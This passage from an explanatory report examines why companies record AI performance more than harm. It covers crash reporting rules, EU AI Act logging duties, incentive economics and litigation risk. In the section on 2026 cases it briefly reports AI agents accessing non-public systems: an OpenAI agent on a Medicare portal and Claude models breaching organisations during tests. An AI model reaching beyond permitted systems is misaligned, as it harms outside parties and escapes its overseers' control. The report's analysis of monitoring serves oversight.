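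| Less damage, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The order covers crashes on public roads in which the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of the crash. A crash therefore still counts if the system returns control to the driver one second before impact. A collision between two other vehicles also counts if a car equipped with the system contributed to it by braking suddenly.

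The deadlines start when the company has notice of the crash. News reports, customer complaints and lawsuits count as notice, even if the company hasn't confirmed them. A company that fails to report may face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but a company can ask it to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. These may be the most useful fields for outside researchers, who would struggle to tell whether a software update had made the cars more dangerous without them.

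### Why a count of crashes is not a crash rate

NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so the published crash counts are not adjusted for either. It also notes that the number of reports depends on how a company learns of crashes. A robotaxi typically records detailed data and can send it to its operator quickly. A privately owned car with Level 2 assistance may send nothing, so the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it.

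Put together, the expected number of reports is

reports = miles × crashes per mile × share of crashes that the company learns about

Two companies could each report 30 crashes even though one company's cars crash six times as often per mile as the other's. If the first company's cars drove 30 million miles and it learned of every crash, they crashed once per million miles. If the second company's cars drove 10 million miles and it learned of only half their crashes, they actually crashed 60 times, or six times per million miles.

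A count of zero crashes is just as hard to interpret when the distance driven is unknown, because the count alone puts no upper bound on the crash rate. If the distance were known to be 30 million miles, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of one crash per 10 million miles.

Changes to the order also make crash counts harder to compare over time. The previous version required reports of all crashes involving automated driving systems, without a $1,000 threshold, according to *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA's request to keep collecting the data for another three years. A drop in reported crashes after June 2025 may therefore be due to the new rule rather than safer cars.

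The earlier version also required companies to file a report in months when they had nothing to report. NHTSA dropped this duty, along with several others, and estimates that the yearly burden on companies fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208. A month without a report may now mean either that the company heard of no crashes or that it failed to report one.

NHTSA had also given companies only one day to report the most serious crashes. It extended the deadline to five days because its own follow-up often began several days later, so faster reports were not much use.

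NHTSA plans to go beyond counting events with a rule on automated driving that would identify metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes", according to a federal agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office. NHTSA's current crash order requires no such metric.

### Logs and incidents under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on logging. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for credit assessment, employment and law enforcement, as well as AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it, such as a bank that buys a credit-scoring model.

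| Duty | Who has it | What it involves | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events that help to identify risks and support monitoring | Throughout the system's life |
| Keeping the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls | Store them for a period that suits the system's purpose | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
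| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Throughout the system's life |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | Report them to the national authority | Usually 15 days after learning of them, 10 for a death, and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. It can also be a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. This definition is broader than the American ones, because a loan model that illegally discriminated against women could meet it without injuring anyone. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, since separate device rules already cover injuries.

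Most providers have no such duties yet. The duties would have begun on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and delayed them. According to National Law Review, stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit and employment, now have until 2 December 2027. AI in products that already fall under EU safety law has until 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers most duties in the Act's third chapter, which includes the articles on logs. The rules on monitoring and incident reports are in a later chapter but concern the same high-risk systems, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* also connects them with the grace period. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the European Commission still has to publish guidance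 on post-market monitoring.

So nobody can yet study whether the Act changes what companies log. Its text does show that they will mainly have to record events. Suppose the fictional hospital's log reads "02:13, patient aged 81, model: not urgent" and then "02:31, nurse: urgent". Keeping a thousand such entries a day would largely meet the duty to log. Somebody would still have to pick out the 150 patients aged 75 or over and count the 13 reversals to calculate that nurses had overruled the model for 8.7% of them.

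The Act requires few specific calculations of this kind, and those it mentions concern performance or testing. Article 15 requires providers to state in the instructions for use a system's level of accuracy and the metric used to measure it. Article 9 requires them to test the system against metrics chosen in advance. No article requires them to calculate an override rate or the number of harmful events per 10,000 decisions. The monitoring plan could include both, depending on the provider and the Commission's guidance.

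The Act also specifies which fields a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. The Act has no equivalent list for triage models, so a provider could decide that the nurse's final decision belongs in a different system.

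Six months may also be too short to judge the outcome. In the earlier loan example, 28 of the 35 defaults happened after the third month. A lender that deleted each log entry after six months might be unable to find out why its model had approved people who defaulted in month nine. Financial institutions keep these logs under their own record-keeping rules, which may require them to keep the logs longer. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants may have no such rule, and data-protection law may give it reason to delete the logs as soon as it can.

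### Three cases from 2026

The deadlines in all these regimes start when a company learns of an event, so they do not limit how long the event can go unnoticed. Two incidents with AI agents show how long that can be.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, and it reported the incident to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

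| | If OpenAI learned on 1 August | If OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Event to discovery | 44 days | 74 days |
| Discovery to report | 40 days | 10 days |

A rule like the EU's 15-day deadline could have shortened only the delay between OpenAI learning of the event and the Australian government hearing about it. If OpenAI had learned of the event on 1 August and taken the full 15 days, the government would still have heard 59 days after it happened. For OpenAI to learn of it earlier, a person or program would have had to check the agent's activity sooner.

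OpenAI could later date the access, so some trace of it must have survived in either the company's logs or the portal's. It isn't clear from the dates who first read that trace, but at least six weeks passed, so no alert reached the company promptly. Of the six stages of monitoring described at the start, the one that failed was probably "detect".

The second case is Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure of incidents dating back to April, reported by Anadolu Agency in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest incident was therefore about three or four months old when it became public. Anthropic may have discovered it well before then, so discovery took at most that long. Disclosing several months of incidents together suggests that the company reviewed older records, which it could do only because it had kept them.

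These incidents also make it harder to separate testing from monitoring. A team that believes its test is isolated has little reason to watch for harm to outsiders, and would normally look at whether the model completed the task. An agent that strays into somebody else's system may still complete its task, so its success rate and response time could look normal. A count of connections to systems outside a permitted list would be a better safety metric. It needs no labels, and once somebody has written the list, the team can calculate it from an ordinary log of the agent's actions.

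In the third case, the regulator recorded the problem. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes the letter, which mentions cars that drove into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. A car that delays an ambulance for four minutes may contribute to a death without hitting anything. The crash order doesn't require its operator to report the delay unless there is also a crash, although NHTSA can still investigate. The car's own data would probably include the stop, since it constantly tracks its position, but the stop might look the same as waiting in traffic.

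The two AI companies' delays and the driverless car cases can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen, because they are only the ones somebody eventually noticed. Incidents that take the longest to discover are the least likely to have come out yet, so the average delay among known incidents is probably shorter than the average among all incidents.

### Does compulsion change what companies record?

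The best evidence that reporting requirements change what companies report comes from driving. Before the crash order, according to NHTSA, its reporting rules covered deaths only if someone had already made a claim or alleged a defect. The reports arrived quarterly and did not identify vehicles with driving automation. Companies now have to report within days and state whether the system was engaged. Without a comparison group, we can't rule out that some companies would have started to publish such data anyway, but competing manufacturers seem unlikely to have all adopted the same form voluntarily.

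Medical devices provide weaker evidence because the reporting system is decades older than the AI products, so nobody can observe what their manufacturers would have recorded without it. Still, the database includes reports of injuries and dangerous malfunctions, neither of which the focus groups said they captured.

Companies also seem to record little beyond what the rule specifies. A manufacturer must update its crash report if it receives new information, but NHTSA notes that manufacturers have no duty to seek it out. Those that fear a lawsuit have a further reason not to. Companies can even benefit under the rule from having less data, since a car that sends nothing back to its maker generates fewer reports and makes the fleet look safer. Also requiring companies to be able to detect serious crashes would remove some of that advantage.

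Under-reporting hides the total amount of harm, and without denominators regulators can't calculate how risky each use is. The missing denominators should be much easier to fix. A robotaxi operator almost certainly knows how far its cars drive, and the developer of a cloud-based scan reader knows how many scans it has processed. Regulators could ask for that number on a form that companies already fill in. For privately owned cars and devices that work offline, the company would have to estimate it.

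The EU's rules could come closest to producing a real rate of harmful events. Automatic logs would show how many decisions a system made, and incident reports would show how many of them led to serious harm. But these records may be held separately, because the deployer often keeps the logs while the provider reports incidents to the authority. To calculate harmful events per 10,000 decisions, a provider would need the number of decisions from each of its customers. The Commission could recommend collecting these numbers in its guidance on monitoring.

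## Incentives: why an organisation may record performance first

Where no law requires a company to record harm, its decision to do so depends on the drawbacks and benefits of keeping the records. These can favour performance data even if everyone in the company cares about safety.

### Rewards for what is easy to measure

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) make the best-known economic version of this argument in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. When a job has several parts, pay that depends on one part draws effort away from the others. In their example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may teach the tested skills and neglect curiosity and good writing.

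It helps to start with a single task. An employer pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit of a measured result, which is the worker's effort plus random noise with variance v. An amount of effort e is worth e to the employer and costs the worker ce²/2, so c sets how steeply the cost rises. The worker stops when a little more effort would cost as much as it earns, at e = α/c. But a higher α also makes the worker's pay depend more on luck, which costs the worker rα²v/2, where r is their aversion to risk. The combined gain of employer and worker is

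α/c − α²/(2c) − rα²v/2

and it is largest when

α = 1 / (1 + rcv)

Suppose r and c are both 1. If accuracy has a noise of 0.25, its best reward weight is 0.8. If the count of harmful events has a noise of 9, its best weight is only 0.1, although the employer values both kinds of effort equally.

The formula also gives a reason to record only one of the two metrics. With the best weights, the combined gain is 0.4 from rewarding accuracy and 0.05 from rewarding safety. If each metric costs 0.1 to build, only the accuracy metric is worth building. Better data would change that, but if noise falls in proportion to the number of independent labelled outcomes, the safety metric would need 36 times as many outcomes to match the accuracy metric.

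The formula assumes that pay rises linearly with the measured result, the noise is normally distributed, and the employer doesn't mind risk. It also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated and that effort on one task doesn't make the other more tiring. Holmström and Milgrom think the model best suits pay over a period of a month to a year. They also show that similar problems arise even without a risk-averse worker, whenever the employer can't adequately observe what it wants.

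The assumption that the tasks don't interfere is the least realistic for an engineer with 40 hours a week. Suppose that extra work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other by half as much as it raises its own. Holmström and Milgrom's general formula then gives a best weight of 0.46 for accuracy and 0.09 for safety. Accuracy is as easy to measure as before, but a strong reward for it now does damage. If the employer kept the old weights of 0.8 and 0.1, the engineer would put 0.4 units less effort into safety than with no bonus at all. With the new weights, the loss is 0.18 units. (This assumes that engineers do some of both kinds of work without a bonus, as Holmström and Milgrom assume of teachers.)

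In the extreme case, every hour the engineer spends on accuracy is an hour not spent on safety. If the employer can't measure safety at all, any bonus for accuracy will lead the engineer to spend all their time on accuracy. When both tasks are essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even if the engineer doesn't mind risk.

So the theory does little to justify an employer that rewards performance heavily and hopes for safety as well. According to MIT Sloan, Holmström mentioned the Gulf oil spill in his 2016 Nobel lecture as a case where excessive rewards for output may have led people to compromise on safety.

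There is some evidence of such rewards in AI product teams. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 US product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles. One manager, worried about how much untested AI was being released, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, and 77% named a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like. The second figure also fits the theory, since employers would struggle to reward responsible work that nobody has defined.

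Smith and colleagues also found that six of the eight responsible practices they asked about, including audits and tests for bias, were more common where people reported clear incentives. The survey can't show that the incentives caused the practices. Its respondents were people in any product role who used generative AI at work, and nearly a quarter of them worked in product marketing. The researchers didn't ask what the respondents' systems log.

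In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), an interviewee said that many people who volunteered for responsible-AI work had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023) proposes that companies include the time people spend on such work in their performance indicators, but acknowledges that fairness is hard to quantify. Time is easier to measure, but counting it rewards people for working on fairness whether or not the system becomes fairer.

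### Prevention that nobody sees

Someone who prevents a fault has little to show a manager. If an engineer at the fictional triage hospital had spent a week building a count of empty medication fields, the manager would have noticed a feature left unfinished. If the count had caught the pharmacy fault that night, the manager would have seen nothing unusual the next day.

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors. It describes how staff under pressure can raise output immediately by skipping maintenance, training or documentation. The damage appears months later, when it is hard to connect with the decision that caused it. Time spent on improvement lowers output at first and raises it later, so a manager who judges by this month's results will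 tend to choose the shortcut.

Managers may also learn the wrong lesson from pressing staff to work harder. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager demands six more hours of productive work per person each week. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and four by cutting improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and so overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. Companies then promote the people who rescue failing projects, and those people favour others like themselves.

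These findings come from manufacturing and product development, so applying them to machine-learning monitoring is an extrapolation. The closest evidence from AI organisations is in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, whose interviewees mostly described responsible-AI work as reactive. Several organisations formed a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models close to release.

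People rarely see the failures that monitoring prevents. This explains why teams neglect monitoring in general better than it explains why they neglect safety in particular, because when a drift alert prevents a fall in accuracy, that benefit is just as hard to see. But a team can also show a higher accuracy score to its managers and customers, whereas it has little to show from a safety log until something goes wrong. A team could make prevention more visible by counting the faults it caught before they hurt anyone.

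### Safety as another team's job

Accuracy usually has an obvious owner, because the team that trains a model can calculate it from data they already have. An override rate, by contrast, might need scores from the model team, storage from the platform team and a definition of harm from the safety team.

Suppose, for illustration, that combining these records takes 12 days of work and saves each of the three teams six days of investigation a year. The company would save 18 days in the first year, a net gain of six. But a team that did all the work itself would spend 12 days to save six of its own, so each team has a reason to wait for the others. The same incentive arises whenever one team does the work of keeping a record that mostly helps other teams.

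Smith and colleagues found that some AI product managers, usually at larger and more specialised organisations, had done nothing about responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said. Earlier research had found that engineers and ethics staff saw product managers as the ones who decide such matters, but the managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that senior leaders had set. Each group can therefore reasonably believe that the decision belongs to someone else.

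This is direct evidence about AI teams, but it concerns responsibility for ethics as a whole. The focus groups described earlier are more relevant to logging, because their participants found faults hardest to trace where one team passed data to another.

Holmström and Milgrom's theory gives a reason to split performance and safety work between teams. They find that one person should be responsible for each task, and that the employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A separate safety team on a fixed salary fits that advice well, since no accuracy bonus would compete for its time. But the team still needs data from other teams, and engineers with an accuracy bonus have little reason to spend time supplying it.

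People can share a responsibility without neglecting it. Smith and colleagues cite Sloane and Zakrzewski's 2022 study of German start-ups, in which ethical practices succeeded where people treated them as both an individual and a collective duty. German companies already had a tradition of making decisions as a group, which companies elsewhere may lack.

### Records that can end up in court

A log of harmful outputs could help a company prevent injuries, but it could also help an injured person sue the company. In a lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery.

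Suppose a system has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, for which the company would pay $1 million. A hazard log cuts the chance to 1%, but if an accident still happens, the log proves that the company knew of the danger, and the payout rises to $3 million. The company's expected cost rises from $20,000 to $30,000 even though the accident is half as likely. The log would save the company money only if the payout with the log stayed below $2 million.

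McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that fear of lawsuits is a major reason why companies don't share records of AI harms. He founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, and expected companies to contribute to it. He says that many instead collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". This is an informed opinion rather than a study. If he is right, companies may choose different names for their safety records partly because they fear lawsuits, and researchers who search for "safety" or "harm" would miss some of those records.

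The best study of the effect is a cybersecurity paper, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), for which Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report after a data breach, and about half said their standard practice was to tell investigators not to. Lawyers also often told investigators not to recommend better defences to the client. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that these practices may make it harder for companies to learn from attacks.

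Lawyers can sometimes keep an investigation confidential by running it themselves, because the law protects many communications between lawyers and clients. That protection rarely covers routine security checks done before a breach. When the health insurer Premera tried to withhold its audits from 2013 and 2014, the court ruled that they were normal business functions. Everyday monitoring logs seem closer to those audits than to a lawyer's investigation, so a company that wants to keep them out of court may have to avoid creating them or delete them before a dispute arises.

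AI logs are already part of lawsuits. K&L Gates' *Is AI Generated Content Discoverable* (2026) describes a December 2025 ruling by a New York federal court that a developer's output logs were relevant to a copyright claim. The court considered anonymisation and protective orders enough to address privacy concerns.

Legal advice may restrict a company's research, as a dispute over Meta's research on teenagers shows. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, a judge in Washington, D.C. found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research to limit the company's liability. She ruled that Meta couldn't withhold the documents as confidential legal advice. Meta disagreed and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research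 showing teen harm, judge rules*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued in *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026) that the ruling threatened routine legal advice.

Courts have disagreed on the question. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) reports that the D.C. Court of Appeals refused in July to overturn the ruling because it was not a "clear and indisputable error", which does not mean the court endorsed it. In January, Field (2026) reported in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* that a federal judge in California had reached the opposite conclusion about certain Meta documents.

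The lawyers are cautious because the sums involved are large. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) reports that in a different case against Meta, a jury ordered the company in March to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety.

This evidence does not show that machine-learning engineers leave harm out of their logs for legal reasons. The interviews were about data breaches, and the Meta documents were research on social media. The practitioners' reasons quoted in the surveys did not include legal risk, although an engineer might not know why a company policy exists or might prefer not to say.

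### Pressure to keep records

The law also gives companies reasons to keep records. *The Documentation Paradox* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by a lawyer at the bank Société Générale, explains that directors in Delaware can defend themselves against claims of poor oversight with evidence that they built a monitoring system. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers some protection to companies that can show they follow the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk-management framework.

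Records can also help a company show that its system didn't cause an injury. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, lists version histories, evidence of human review, and records of how a company detected and fixed incidents among the documents that may settle such disputes early. Corporate Compliance Insights points out that people who sue can cite widely recognised risks, such as bias and data drift, as evidence that the harm was foreseeable. If courts accept this, a company may gain little protection from keeping no records and claiming it didn't know about the risk.

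However, a company can often show diligence with policies and meeting minutes, without calculating how many people its system harmed. The bank lawyer himself advises companies to decide in advance which AI records to keep and to delete the rest automatically wherever the law allows. He is mainly concerned with workplace tools such as meeting transcribers, but a company that applied the same policy to a live chatbot could lose the text it needed to investigate a complaint.

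In cybersecurity, Schwarcz and colleagues found that insurers' involvement tended to discourage written records, even though insurers pay for accidents and could charge less to companies with good safety records. Lawyers routinely refused to give insurers written documents about a breach, for fear of losing confidentiality. Lawyers who specialised in breaches and got much of their work through insurers were especially likely to insist on no final report. Insurers of AI systems could avoid this problem by asking for routine counts before any accident happens.

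Business customers can put requirements into contracts, as they already do for cybersecurity precautions. A hospital buying a triage model could require monthly reports of how often staff override it. Both sides would probably find this easier to agree on before the sale than after an accident.

Concern for reputation can help or hinder responsible AI work. Some interviewees in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* won support for their work by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. But a company that fears bad publicity may prefer not to write the problem down.

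Regulation can make safety records a routine part of work, as compulsory reporting has done for crashes and medical devices. The prospect of an audit may be enough to make an organisation keep them. One of Smith and colleagues' interviewees described an internal tool that stores the source and licence of every piece of data so that compliance or security staff can check them later. McGregor notes that a Californian law, SB 53, requires reports of only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. A US bill from June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define a much wider range of incidents, with voluntary reporting at first.

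### What each explanation predicts

Compulsory reporting would probably increase records of harm whatever the cause of the gap, so it can't show which explanation is right. Changes that matter under only one or two explanations make better tests. For example, cheaper labels should lead teams to record more harm if measurement is the obstacle, but should make little difference if the teams are afraid of lawsuits. Several explanations may also hold at once, and then removing one obstacle may achieve little until the company removes the next.

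| Explanation | Where researchers observed it | What should narrow the gap | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is harder to measure, so rewards favour performance | Rewards for shipping: AI product teams. The measurement model: economic theory | Cheaper labels, or weaker rewards for shipping | Teams with cheap, reliable labels for harm still record only performance |
| Nobody sees the benefit of prevention | Manufacturing and product development; carried over to machine learning | Regular counts of faults caught before they hurt anyone | Managers who see these counts still give safety logging no more time |
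| Each team leaves safety to another | AI product teams, for ethics in general | One owner with access to every team's records | The gap is just as wide where one team runs the whole system |
| Records of hazards create legal risk | Cybersecurity; for AI harms, informed opinion | Legal protection for incident records | Protected companies record no more harm than others |
| Tools record speed and cost by default | Software for language models, though nobody has measured the effect on teams | Ready-made panels for overrides and harmful outputs | Teams leave the new panels empty |
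| Nobody requires records of harm | Reporting rules for cars and medical devices | Compulsory reporting, mainly for the events that the rule names | Companies under a new rule report no more than similar companies without one |
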